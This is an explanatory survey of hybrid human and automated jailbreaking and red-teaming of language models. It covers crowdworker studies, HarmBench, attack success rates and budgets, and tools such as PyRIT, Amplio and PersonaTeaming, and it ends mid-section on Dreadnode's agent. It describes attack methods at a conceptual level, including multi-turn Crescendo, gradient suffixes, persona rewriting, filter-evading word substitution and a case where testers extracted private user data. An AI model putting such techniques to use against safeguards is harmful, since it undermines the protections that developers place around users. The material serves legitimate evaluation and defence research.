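# Combining human jailbreak strategies with automated attacks on language models

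## What a jailbreak is and how human and automated attackers differ

A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. (A language model is a program that generates text in reply to text; ChatGPT runs on one.) Developers want to find the jailbreaks in their own models before somebody with bad intentions does. People who look for jailbreaks with permission are called red-teamers, after the side that plays the enemy in a military exercise. They can write attacks by hand or use software to generate far more of them. In a hybrid pipeline, people supply tactics, examples or judgement, and software uses these to produce attacks in large numbers. The practical question is whether hybrids match expert humans at lower cost.

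### Refusal training and a harmless example

Models learn to refuse through extra training, mostly of two kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example conversations that contain the replies it should give, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Both methods make refusal likely, but not certain, for requests that resemble the ones in training. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists a family of attacks that work by rewording or encoding a request until it no longer resembles the training examples.

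Suppose a bookshop trains its chat assistant to keep the endings of detective novels secret. A tester asks who the murderer is, and the assistant declines. She then says that her reading group has finished the book and needs discussion questions on the last chapter, and the assistant writes a list that names the murderer. This is a jailbreak, in which the tester is the attacker and the assistant is the target model. If a second language model had written her messages, it would be the attacker model. The judge is the person or program that decides whether the reply gave away the ending.

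A single-turn attack uses one prompt, while a multi-turn attack uses several, so the attacker can read each reply before choosing the next step. The tester also had black-box access, meaning she could see the assistant's inputs and outputs but not its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or gradients (which show how the output would shift if the input changed).

### What people do well and what software does well

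People come up with new attacks that automated methods do not necessarily rediscover. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. They included machine learning engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a weed farm. They needed only plain language, and most did it out of curiosity and for fun. The researchers identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interviews. According to Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, some human strategies do not emerge naturally from automated pipelines but transfer well to other models once a person has found them. Their examples include the multi-turn attacks that Li and colleagues studied with human testers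 in 2024.

People also use what they learn from one reply to decide what to try next. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Microsoft's red team. Using handwritten prompts, the testers got a system to reveal the names of its internal functions, then to write a script that called those functions. They ran the script to extract private user data. The second step depended on the function names revealed in the first.

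But human attackers are slow, expensive and uneven. The best-known early attempt to scale up their work was Anthropic's study *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers to talk an AI assistant into saying harmful things, usually over one to four turns, and collected 38,961 attacks. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much better at it than others. Some, paid by the task, began filling in the blanks of a single sentence pattern, which a short script could do. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code out of the models, and the crowd's data lacked a class of role-play attacks that the researchers had found informally among themselves. The paper calls fully manual red teaming "expensive (and possibly slow)" at scale. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft similarly report that, after more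 than 80 operations on over 100 products, fully manual testing had become impractical and their operators now rely heavily on a software framework.

Automated attackers can make far more attempts than any group of people would. Panfilov and colleagues tested attacker models against target models in more than 600 pairings, with 50 harmful requests per pairing and up to 25 attempts at each request. If every attempt is used, that comes to some 750,000 for each attack method. Software can also find text that no person would think to type. One well-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for a string of odd characters that makes a model comply when added to a request. But GCG needs the model's weights, which most commercial systems do not expose, and Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that hand-made jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than GCG-style strings do.

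Another argument for automating attacks is that it spares people from reading vile material all day. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) lists this alongside cost and time as a standard reason to automate, but warns that relying too heavily on automation erodes the agency that makes human testers useful. The 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues provides only weak evidence of distress, since the workers they surveyed felt mostly positive about the task. However, the researchers had put much effort into warnings and support, and the well-being survey they gave transcript reviewers was optional, so the findings are limited evidence of how workers fare on worse-run projects.

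Automated attackers have typical failings of their own. *Attack Atlas* (2024) criticizes PAIR and TAP, two methods in which an attacker model repeatedly revises its prompts in response to the target's replies, for producing attacks that lack variety and sometimes stray from the goal. Models stronger than the attackers of 2024 may have fewer of these problems, since Panfilov and colleagues found that success rises almost linearly with the attacker model's general capability. They also found that success falls sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker, so they forecast that human red-teamers will succeed less often as targets improve. However, no people took part in the experiment. The forecast represents a human as an attacker with a fixed score on a multiple-choice exam, which is a crude stand-in, and a person with good software could become more capable.

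### Attack success rate and the number of attempts

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the judge counts at least one success within the allowed budget. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate usually counts goals reached rather than attacks that worked. A request counts as a success even if ten thousand attempts fail and only one works.

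The number of attempts strongly affects whether an attacker succeeds. If each attempt on a request has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

| Attempts allowed | 1% chance per attempt | 10% chance per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99% |
| 392 | 98% | over 99% |

The last row comes from a real case. Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded on 89% of requests against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method sampled 392 replies per request and kept the most promising one, while GCG got a single reply. A method that works once in a hundred tries would look nearly perfect with 392 replies per request and nearly useless with one.

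The success rate over repeated attempts also depends on how the chances of success are spread across requests. Suppose each of ten requests has a 20% chance of success per attempt. The expected success rate is 20% with one attempt each and 89% with ten. If instead two of the requests always succeed and eight never do, the rate stays at 20% however many attempts are made. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they made a model's replies more random. The average success rate on one attempt barely changed over most settings, but the chances spread over more requests and the best-of-49 rate rose.

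They then sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier comparison, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model. The two figures are close, though not strictly comparable because the judges differed. Any hybrid attack that gets many attempts ought to beat simple repetition before researchers credit its success to the human strategies.

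### HarmBench

Much of the research on automated attacks relies on one shared test, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). It contains 510 harmful requests, of which 400 are text only and 110 come with an image. They cover seven subject areas, including cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological weapons. An attack method turns each request into test prompts, the target model replies, and a program called a classifier sorts the replies into successes and failures.

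The HarmBench classifier is a language model fine-tuned for the task. Its judgements matched human labels on 93.2% of replies, compared with 88.4% for a GPT-4 judge from an earlier paper and 69.9% for a method that mainly looks for refusal phrases. It counts an attack as successful if the target model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the result is faulty code for a malicious program. This is meant to measure willingness separately from competence. A high HarmBench score therefore shows that the target failed to refuse, but it is weaker evidence of how much danger the replies would have caused.

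Before HarmBench, results from different papers could hardly be compared. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine evaluation set-ups and showed that changing the maximum length of the target model's replies moved the success rate by up to 30%. They fixed that length and supplied a separate classifier for use in developing attacks, so that nobody would tune an attack to fool the classifier used for final scoring. They tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and found that no attack worked on every model, and that every model was vulnerable to at least one attack.

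HarmBench includes a method called "Human Jailbreaks", which pastes each harmful request into a fixed set of templates that people had posted online. The name can mislead because no person reads the model's replies and adjusts the attack. Outperforming these templates is therefore much easier for an automated attack than outperforming a human expert.

### Where human knowledge enters a pipeline

Sorting hybrid attacks by the form of the human contribution is useful because that form largely determines how the software can use it.

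| What people contribute | In the bookshop | What the software does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live work at the keyboard, with tools | The tester decides what to send next | Suggests wordings, sends variants, sorts replies |
| A template | A finished message with a gap for any book title | Fills the gap, mutates the text, keeps what works |
| A tactic | The idea of posing as someone who has read the book | Applies the idea to new requests and mixes it with others |
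| A recorded conversation | The transcript of a successful attempt | Trains an attacker model to imitate it |
| A written strategy | A plan of what to raise first and what to hold back | Has an attacker model carry out the plan and adapt it |

As the human contribution becomes more abstract, from template to tactic to strategy, the attacker model has to supply more of the skill. A script that can paste text is enough to use a template, but using a written strategy requires a model that can follow it.

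The same attack can be carried out by hand or automated. NIST gives the example of Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that starts with innocent-looking messages. Its inventors first carried it out by hand, then had another language model write the messages. Much of what the literature calls automated red teaming also involves some human work. Panfilov and colleagues note that even in "fully automated" attacks, the attacker model typically works from instructions containing examples that people selected.

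### What matching expert humans requires

A claim that an automated pipeline matches expert humans means little unless both attack the same target with the same requests, are scored by the same judge, and have a stated budget.

A fair comparison between human and automated attackers requires requests that are actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published set of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts included requests for tips on using adult dating apps, on which every attacker scores well. Both kinds of attacker must also target the same model with the same settings and protections. The original HarmBench comparison left out external filters that screen inputs and outputs, so an automated attack's score there can't easily be compared with the score of an expert who had to get past such filters.

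Comparing attacks fairly requires using the same judge for both, but that may not be enough, because a judge can make different mistakes on different material. Suppose two attacks each actually succeed half the time. On the first, the judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly passes 30% of the failures, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly passes 16% of the failures, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge is 80% accurate in both cases. This is a real concern when one attacker writes ordinary English and the other appends strings of gibberish, which can provoke nonsense replies that judges mistake for compliance. Using human judges doesn't remove the problem. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate a sample of attacks again, agreement on which had succeeded was only poor to fair.

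The budget is the easiest condition to misrepresent. An expert who succeeds on 40% of requests in one conversation each looks worse than a program that reaches 64% with 25 attempts at each request, but the program may succeed on only 4% of individual attempts. Human budgets can hide repetition too. The 2022 crowdworkers saw two candidate replies at every turn and picked the more harmful, which gave them two chances per message. A fair report would give the number of attempts and replies for both sides, along with working hours and computing bills so that readers could calculate the cost per success. It would also describe the human attackers, because the 324 crowdworkers differed so much. Even then, the result would hold only for the budget tested. NIST cautions that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, more resources or better luck could exploit.

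## Tools that help people write adversarial examples

In the simplest hybrid pipeline, a person writes the attacks with help from software that shows where the target model is weak or suggests what to type next. Between 2018 and 2022, three research teams built tools of this kind and tested them on question-answering systems and a text classifier. None of these models had refusal training, so an attack succeeded when the model made a mistake that a careful reader would not make. Researchers call an input that causes such a mistake an adversarial example. A jailbreak is an adversarial example that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

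### Writing against a live model

All three tools rely on model-in-the-loop data collection, in which a writer types an example and sees within seconds how the model responds. If the model gets it right, the writer edits the example and tries again. Other people then check the examples that fooled the model, because a writer can appear to fool a question-answering system by marking a wrong answer as correct. The confirmed failures become training data for the next version of the model, or a test set for other models.

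*Adversarial NLI* (2019) was an early large project of this kind. NLI, or natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. People wrote examples meant to fool a model over three rounds. After each round the researchers trained a new model and set aside a new test set, so the writers faced a stronger model each time. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, then sorted the examples by hand to find which kinds of reasoning the models still got wrong. *Dynabench* (2021) made the procedure available for many tasks on an open-source web platform, on the hypothesis that the field would progress faster if its tests kept changing.

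Writing adversarial examples unaided takes more work as models improve. In *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers were offered a bonus for each question that a strong question-answering model answered incorrectly. Fewer than 2% of the unaided workers' questions caused an error, and each confirmed error took 81 minutes of work.

### Showing writers what the model reacts to

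One way to help people write adversarial examples is to show them why the model answered as it did. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues tried this in *Trick Me If You Can* (2018) with people who write questions for Quizbowl, an American academic quiz. A Quizbowl question is a paragraph whose clues go from hard to easy, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. A good adversarial question keeps the computer guessing wrongly for as long as possible but is still fair to people.

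As the author types, the interface displays the model's top five guesses and the point in the question where it first gets the answer right. It also highlights the words that matter most to the guess. For a neural network, the importance of a word is roughly how far the model's confidence would fall if the word disappeared. Deleting every word in turn would be slow, so the tool uses an approximation. The program represents word *i* as a list of numbers **v**ᵢ, and if *f* is the model's confidence in its guess, then

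importance of word *i* ≈ (∂*f*/∂**v**ᵢ) · **v**ᵢ

The derivative measures how much the confidence changes when the word's numbers change slightly. Multiplying the derivative by those numbers estimates the effect of setting them all to zero.

Wallace and colleagues describe how a writer edits a question about Brahms to mislead a question-answering system. The writer's first sentence names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed Brahms the music on which he based his variations on a theme by Haydn, and the system answers correctly at once. Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so the writer replaces it with a description of Pohl's job as an archivist and adds other details. The system then changes its answer to Chopin. It answers correctly again when the next sentence gives the title of the variations, but not after the writer translates the title into German.

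In this way 115 authors wrote 1,213 questions. People found them no harder than ordinary ones. In a test with 60 questions of each kind, players answered 89.7% of the new questions correctly and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Computers did much worse on the new questions. The accuracy of a model that no author had attacked fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on the new ones. A stronger system that had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions lost 300–30 to a comparable team on the new ones.

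How well the questions transferred to other models depended on which model the writers worked against. Questions written against a search-engine-style system also reduced the neural networks' performance, but questions written against a neural network barely affected the search system. Similarly, a red-teamer who practises on one model may find tricks that work only on that model.

The effect of the highlights themselves is harder to judge, because Wallace and colleagues compared the new questions with ordinary quiz questions and had no group write adversarial questions without the highlights. The editing records include cases where the highlights helped and cases where they didn't. In a question about conic sections, one question writer replaced a phrase containing the highlighted words "ellipse" and "parabola" with a phrase about volume, and the system answered "sphere". Another repeatedly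 edited a question by following the highlights, never fooled the model, and gave up.

### Suggesting whole questions

Bartolo and colleagues went further and let software draft questions. Their crowdworkers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote five questions about it, and marked each answer in the text. Workers in the assisted groups could press a button to get a question from a second language model, then accept, edit or ignore it. In some groups, the software also proposed the answer.

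The researchers varied the generator's training data and how they chose which of its questions to suggest to workers. They suggested the questions that the generator rated most likely, those on which the target was least confident, or those that the target had already answered badly. They randomly assigned workers to twenty settings, including two unassisted groups for comparison, and collected 2,000 validated questions in each.

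The rows below come from the groups that were offered a bonus for beating the target. In the three assisted rows, writers used a generator trained on earlier adversarial questions.

| Help given | Median time per question | Questions that beat the target | Working time per confirmed failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.5 seconds | 1.9% | 81 minutes |
| Questions the target had answered badly | 63.9 seconds | 6.3% | 21 minutes |
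| Likely questions, with answers | 38.5 seconds | 5.6% | 16 minutes |
| Questions the target had answered badly, with answers | 44.2 seconds | 9.5% | 11 minutes |

The paper's abstract reports a speed-up of over 30% and more than five times the fooling rate. Both figures are correct, but they come from different settings. Workers who received likely questions with answers were the fastest, at 37% faster than workers without help, and their fooling rate tripled. The fivefold increase required suggestions that had already fooled the target model, and the best of those groups was 28% faster. Without suggested answers, workers in six of the nine settings took longer per question than people with no help. They still needed less time per confirmed failure in all nine, because many more of their questions fooled the model.

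The last row also leaves unclear how much of the attacking the workers did. The software had already tried its questions on the target and ranked the most damaging ones first, so the worker's main job was to decide whether a suggestion made sense and fix it if it did not. Bartolo and colleagues compare the version with suggested answers to a checking task. Even workers who had no target to beat and no bonus for beating one fooled the model with 4.0% of their questions when they received suggestions picked for defeating it. That is more than twice the rate of unaided workers who were trying to fool it.

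The time per failure counts only human minutes, not the software's own attempts on the target, which a fair measure of effort would include. It is still useful if human time is the scarce resource. In some later projects, software did all the drafting. For example, Allen, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?*, describe a dataset for which GPT-3 wrote the examples and people evaluated them.

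### Suggesting single words

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is the closest of the three studies to jailbreaking. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier serving as a safety filter was meant to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. The attackers, mostly paid contractors, looked for sentences that described an injury but that the classifier scored as safe.

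The researchers collected attacks in three rounds and retrained the classifier after each. In the first, people wrote attacks unaided, seeing only the classifier's score. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those attacks with new names and details, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. In the third, contractors used a tool to rewrite violent snippets. It highlights in yellow the words that most affect the score. Clicking a word opens a list of plausible replacements from a separate language model, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

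A log of one attack shows how the writer and the tool divide the work. The snippet starts with a score of 0.67, and anything under 0.05 counts as beating the filter. The tool's suggested replacements lower the score to 0.066 but muddle the story, so the writer adds a clause by hand, which raises it to 0.11. More replacements lower it to 0.0059, another repair by hand raises it to 0.072, and after 23 minutes the writer submits a version that scores 0.002. The tool's replacements can lower the score even when they make the text less coherent, so the writer has to keep the story readable and make sure somebody in it still gets hurt.

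The researchers measured how much the tool helped by timing contractors with and without it as they attacked the original classifier and the classifier that had completed all three rounds of adversarial training.

| Target | Without the tool | With the tool | Speed-up | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) | 1.5 times | 35% |
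| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) | 1.7 times | 41% |

The times are averages per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, and the last two columns are calculated from them by division. The tool seems to help slightly more against the harder target, but the interval of 31 to 67 minutes is too wide to be sure. The tool did not seem to become less useful as the target improved. But retraining helped the defender more than the tool helped the attacker, because contractors with the tool took longer on average to beat the retrained classifier than contractors without it took to beat the original.

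These gains are much smaller than those in Bartolo and colleagues' best setting, where working time per failure fell sevenfold. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but one likely reason is that Ziegler and colleagues' tool proposed single words, so the contractor had to find a whole attack in small steps.

Human labellers confirmed an injury in 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites used for training, 46% of the unaided attacks, and only 21% of GPT-3's paraphrases. Paraphrasing therefore multiplied the number of snippets by about eight but the number of real failures by only about four. In the final test sets, two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial snippets, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones.

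The team also tried to replace human attackers by training a language model to write snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. The model often wrote harmless sentences that one classifier wrongly flagged, and its examples lacked variety.

This tool is hard to apply to chat assistants because it depends on a score that changes slightly with every edit, and its highlights require gradients. A tester with black-box access usually sees only a refusal or an answer. The method is better suited to developers testing their own models or classifiers that screen conversations. The 2022 target model was also tiny by current standards, with 304 million weights, so testers should not expect the same times today.

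### Whether tools narrow what people find

A tool that makes one kind of attack easy could lead everyone to write that kind. This would be a serious fault in red-teaming, because developers want to find as many different weaknesses as possible, and many variations on one attack reveal little more than the original.

Most of the attacks that Ziegler and colleagues' contractors wrote with the tool involved indirect injuries, such as a remark implying that a character had died in the past. Many were borderline, partly because the test labellers had no "unsure" option. The tool evidently did not prevent direct attacks, because one of the researchers used it for about an hour and found a sentence that the classifier let through, in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. The researchers attributed the difference partly to people's own heuristics and concluded that human attackers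 need better training. They did not compare the variety of assisted and unaided attacks, so the tool may also have contributed to the contractors' focus on indirect injuries.

Feedback can change what people write even when a tool offers no suggestions. The best evidence is a randomised experiment by Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. Crowdworkers wrote questions about the same passages, either trying to fool a live model or with no model, and each of three groups produced about 50,000 questions. One group wrote against BERT, a language model from 2018. In matching sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of those written without a model began with "when", compared with 103 in a random sample of those written against BERT and 50 of those that fooled it.

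Writers moved away from date questions, presumably because they noticed that BERT was good at them. Keeping only the successes then removed about half of the date questions that remained. A red team that saves only its successful attacks applies the same filter, so its records will underrepresent whatever the target handles well. The records are still fine as a list of known weaknesses, but they give a misleading picture of what people tried.

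Eric Wallace, who led the quiz study, also led a longer experiment that found more variety when writers faced a regularly retrained model. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of natural language inference, with separate groups of crowdworkers facing no model, a fixed model, or a model retrained after every round. The retrained-model group used about 10% more distinct word pairs than the no-model group, but their sentences were also about 20% longer, which would raise that count anyway. A fairer measure is how closely each example resembles its nearest neighbour in the set, where a lower score means more variety. The retrained-model group scored 39.5 and the no-model group 41.2, while the fixed-model group did very slightly worse at 41.9. Retraining probably explains the difference, because once the model has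 learned from a trick, the trick stops working and writers have to look for another.

The workers in both experiments saw only the model's answers, so the results don't show what happens when software suggests the text. Bartolo and colleagues did not measure the variety of their assisted questions directly. They treat the fooling rate as an indicator of diversity, but it isn't enough on its own, because repeating one successful trick would raise it. Their tests of models trained on the questions are more informative. On 12 outside datasets, a model trained on the unassisted adversarial questions scored 58.8, while models trained on the 15 assisted adversarial sets scored from 54.5 to 58.4. On the two hardest adversarial tests, however, the best assisted sets were ahead by 6.1 and 3.8 points. Less varied questions would produce this pattern, though other causes are possible. Most of the deficit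 disappeared when the researchers mixed in 2,000 ordinary questions, and two of the assisted sets then beat the unassisted one.

The kind of help probably matters. Showing people what the target model already knows gives them a reason to try something else, whereas ready-made text has the opposite effect. Several quiz writers told Wallace and colleagues that the interface was most useful for exposing "stock" clues, which question writers use repeatedly. One had not realised that Kraków becoming a free city was a stock clue for the Congress of Vienna until the model recognised it immediately. In a sample of 100 questions, 26% used clues that the models had never seen.

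Designers can also ask for variety. *Dynatask* (2022), which describes projects built on Dynabench, reports that a Stanford team collecting examples of positive and negative opinions added prompts to its interface to encourage natural and diverse writing. To remedy skewed questions, Kaushik and colleagues similarly suggest giving workers existing questions to edit.

### Whether the failures make better training data

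Developers collect failures largely to train models on them, with mixed results. Kaushik and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of adversarial or ordinary data. The models trained on adversarial data usually scored higher on other adversarial tests, by 6 to 9 percentage points for one model, but usually scored lower on the 12 outside datasets. BERT, for example, did significantly better on nine of the twelve when trained on ordinary questions. Training on a random sample of the adversarial writers' work also tended to give better results than training on their successful attacks alone, which fits the idea that filtering for success removes useful variety.

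After four rounds of the 20-round experiment, models trained on ordinary examples were still ahead of those trained on adversarial ones. By round 20, the model trained on adversarial examples from the retrained-model group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples, on a test that experts had written without any model in the loop. Wallace and colleagues estimate that each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, and consider it worth the extra expense. However, the experts' test used the same ten paragraphs as the training data, and all the models performed about equally well on outside datasets.

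Ziegler and colleagues' filter shows the same limit in a safety setting. Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to beat it with the kinds of attack it had trained on. On ordinary stories, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, too few misses to reveal anything but a large change. A developer who patches a model using jailbreaks collected this way can expect it to resist similar jailbreaks, but needs separate evidence that it will resist attacks none of the writers thought of.

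## Interfaces for professional red-teamers

Newer interfaces work with black-box access, unlike the word-highlighting tools, because a separate language model writes the suggestions. They are intended for professional testers, who may want software to reword a prompt, show which subjects their existing prompts miss, run a known attack hundreds of times, or sort thousands of replies by severity.

Red-teaming interfaces can be divided into suggestion tools and agents. A suggestion tool proposes prompts, and the red-teamer decides which ones to edit and send. With an agent, the red-teamer states a goal, and the software chooses the attacks, sends them, scores the replies and writes up the results.

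### PyRIT, a toolkit for both kinds of work

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, is the software behind the shift to automation at Microsoft that Bullwinkel and colleagues described. According to SecurityWeek, it began in 2022 as a set of scripts. Microsoft (2024) released it publicly in February 2024.

An operator builds a test from four kinds of parts. A target is a connection to the system under test. A converter rewrites a prompt, for example by translating or encoding it. A scorer judges the reply, and an attack is the procedure that connects the other parts over one or more turns. Microsoft explains in its design notes that operators can stack converters and that a scorer can call a model. In the bookshop, an operator could take the tester's message about her reading group, have a converter translate it into ten languages, send each version fifty times, and have a scorer flag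 any reply that names the murderer. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testing at this scale lets a red team estimate how often a failure occurs.

The documentation for Microsoft's *PyRIT* lists ready-made multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo and TAP, and standard scenarios that cover hundreds of objectives. It also describes CoPyRIT, a graphical interface where people talk to the target themselves and track their findings. Thigpen (2025) announced a preview of an "AI Red Teaming Agent" that builds PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developing AI applications.

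In its February 2024 announcement, which SecurityWeek quoted, Microsoft said that PyRIT does the tedious work and reveals "hot spots" for a professional to explore, but doesn't replace manual red-teaming. This division of labour is plausible, but these sources only describe what the toolkit can do. They don't test how much more a tester finds with it. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), an outside assessment by the Cloud Security Alliance, instead examines how well PyRIT supports tests of threats to AI agents, such as poisoned memory and misused tools.

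### Finding gaps in a set of test prompts

Red teams often keep adding to a collection of test prompts, but gaps in a long list are hard to see. *Exploring Empty Spaces* (Yeh, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents Amplio, a tool built at Apple that displays the collection as a map. Each prompt is a dot, and prompts with similar meanings tend to lie close together, so a blank area suggests a subject that nobody has tried. The bookshop's map might have many dots for prompts about who the murderer is but none for prompts about which characters appear in the sequel, whose answers would reveal who survives.

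The user picks a dot and generates variants of that prompt in one of three ways. The simplest is to give a language model an instruction, which the user writes or chooses from a list of suggestions. The other two methods do arithmetic on the prompt's embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. To blend one prompt with another, Amplio moves part of the way from the first embedding, **s**, to the second, **e**:

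**v** = **s** + α(**e** − **s**)

With α = 0.25, the new embedding lies a quarter of the way along, and another model turns it back into a sentence. The third method adds or subtracts concepts, such as surveillance or fraud. A neural network learned 10,000 concepts from 2.8 million prompts and snippets of conversation. Each concept *j* has a direction **c**ⱼ, and the user gives each chosen concept a weight *w*ⱼ between −1 and 1. The new embedding is **s** + Σ*w*ⱼ**c**ⱼ.

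Eighteen Apple employees with red-teaming experience used Amplio to expand a sample of 1,000 prompts from a dataset published by Anthropic. Each tried all three methods for about eight minutes each, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one method. The study is therefore a controlled comparison of the methods, but nobody worked without Amplio, so it can't show whether the tool works better than expanding the prompts by hand.

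The participants generated 1,218 prompts, or about 68 each, and deleted about three each. One click could produce up to ten prompts, so these totals are a poor measure of effort. Fourteen of the 18 participants ranked the plain language-model method as the most useful, and ten ranked the concept method last. On five-point scales, they gave Amplio 4.67 for ease of use and 4.78 for whether they would use it again. Politeness may have raised these scores somewhat, since they were rating a tool from their own company.

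The two embedding methods sometimes produced nonsense. One participant adjusted the concepts in a prompt about spying on a girlfriend and got a question about watching people's "phones and knees". Another blended a question about state income tax with one about getting a dog drunk, and got a question about whether to learn about responsible pet care first. The language-model method produced better sentences, but they tended to share a structure. Six participants also found that the model helping them refused to write the prompts they wanted.

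Participants rated the variety of the new prompts, and Yeh and colleagues plotted the prompts on the map. Different people had generally filled different gaps, which is encouraging given the risk that ready-made text leads everyone to write the same thing. However, reducing 768 dimensions to two distorts distances, so a blank patch on the map may not be a real gap. Fifteen of the 18 participants also used only concepts that Amplio suggested, and 16 chose their blending partners from its suggestions.

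The study's largest omission is that nobody sent the new prompts to a target model. Participants thought the prompts were varied and relevant, but the study can't show whether any of them would have got a harmful reply. One participant asked for a way to test prompts on a target model, and Yeh and colleagues list this as future work.

### Rewriting prompts in another person's voice

Many automated methods vary a prompt's subject and style but not the kind of person asking. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) adds personas to RainbowPlus, a search that rewrites seed prompts by pairing a category of risk with a style of attack, such as deliberate misspelling. A persona is a description of an imagined user, and a language model rewrites the prompt in that user's voice. In the bookshop example, the persona might be a night porter who reads thrillers between shifts and has to return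 a library book before finishing it.

They first tested a fully automated version, the PersonaTeaming Workflow, on six target models with up to 150 seeds from HarmBench. They wrote some personas by hand and had a model generate others to suit each prompt. In the table, the success rate is the share of individual attacks that worked, rather than the usual share of requests. A "round" is one iteration of the search, and a higher variety score means the prompts share fewer words.

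| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Attacks that succeeded | Rounds with at least one success | Variety score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.3% | 58.2% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 78.0% | 0.580 |
| Political strategist | 21.0% | 67.7% | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 54.5% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 55.3% | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 22.3% | 62.2% | 0.632 |
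| Generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 60.8% | 0.670 |

Expert personas raised the success rate, while ordinary-user personas mainly added variety, though not in every case. Deng and colleagues recommend the generated experts as the best compromise. Their advantage looks smaller in the third column, where the share of rounds with a success rose by only four percentage points, so many of the extra successes probably came in rounds that would have had one anyway. Generated experts raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 11% to 23%, but left it at 19% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o wrote and judged all the attacks, including those against itself.

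These results come from fully automated runs. For the user study, the researchers built the PersonaTeaming Playground, an interface in which people write their own personas, edit the rewritten prompts and ask for more ideas. They recruited 11 industry practitioners through their own networks. Each spent about 10 minutes rewriting prompts by hand, 10 minutes using a fixed list of risk categories and attack styles, and 30 minutes using personas, then took part in an interview.

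Everyone did the three sessions in the same order, so the session without help isn't a proper control. Participants had already practised twice when they started the session with personas, and they had three times as long for it. They may also have been tired. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects from the effect of the tool, and they don't report success rates by session. They still claim in their introduction, based mostly on what participants said, that working with the automated methods made red-teaming more effective overall.

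In their main quantitative result, practitioners who made more edits to the rewritten prompts tended to have more successful attacks (*r* = 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.94), and those who wrote more personas tended to have fewer (*r* = −0.68). The researchers suggest that editing is a better use of time than writing more personas. But an edited prompt is usually another attempt, and more attempts bring more successes even if the edits don't improve the prompts. Writing personas also leaves less time for attempts. The counts are uncertain too, because a participant listed as having no successes is described elsewhere in the paper as having jailbroken the model after editing a prompt.

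The interviews provide better evidence of how practitioners used the suggestions. Prompts generated from their own personas surprised all 11, who said they would not have thought of those directions. Several didn't follow the suggestions closely but used them to find new ideas when they were stuck. One complained that the prompts mostly sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members of it. Another wanted the tool to highlight words likely to trigger a refusal, much as Ziegler and colleagues' tool highlighted words for its filter.

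### An agent that runs the whole test

Dreadnode, which sells an AI security platform, has gone further and automated the choice and execution of attacks. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) argue that toolkits such as PyRIT make operators spend their time writing code instead of probing the target. All three work for Dreadnode, so they are evaluating their own company's product.

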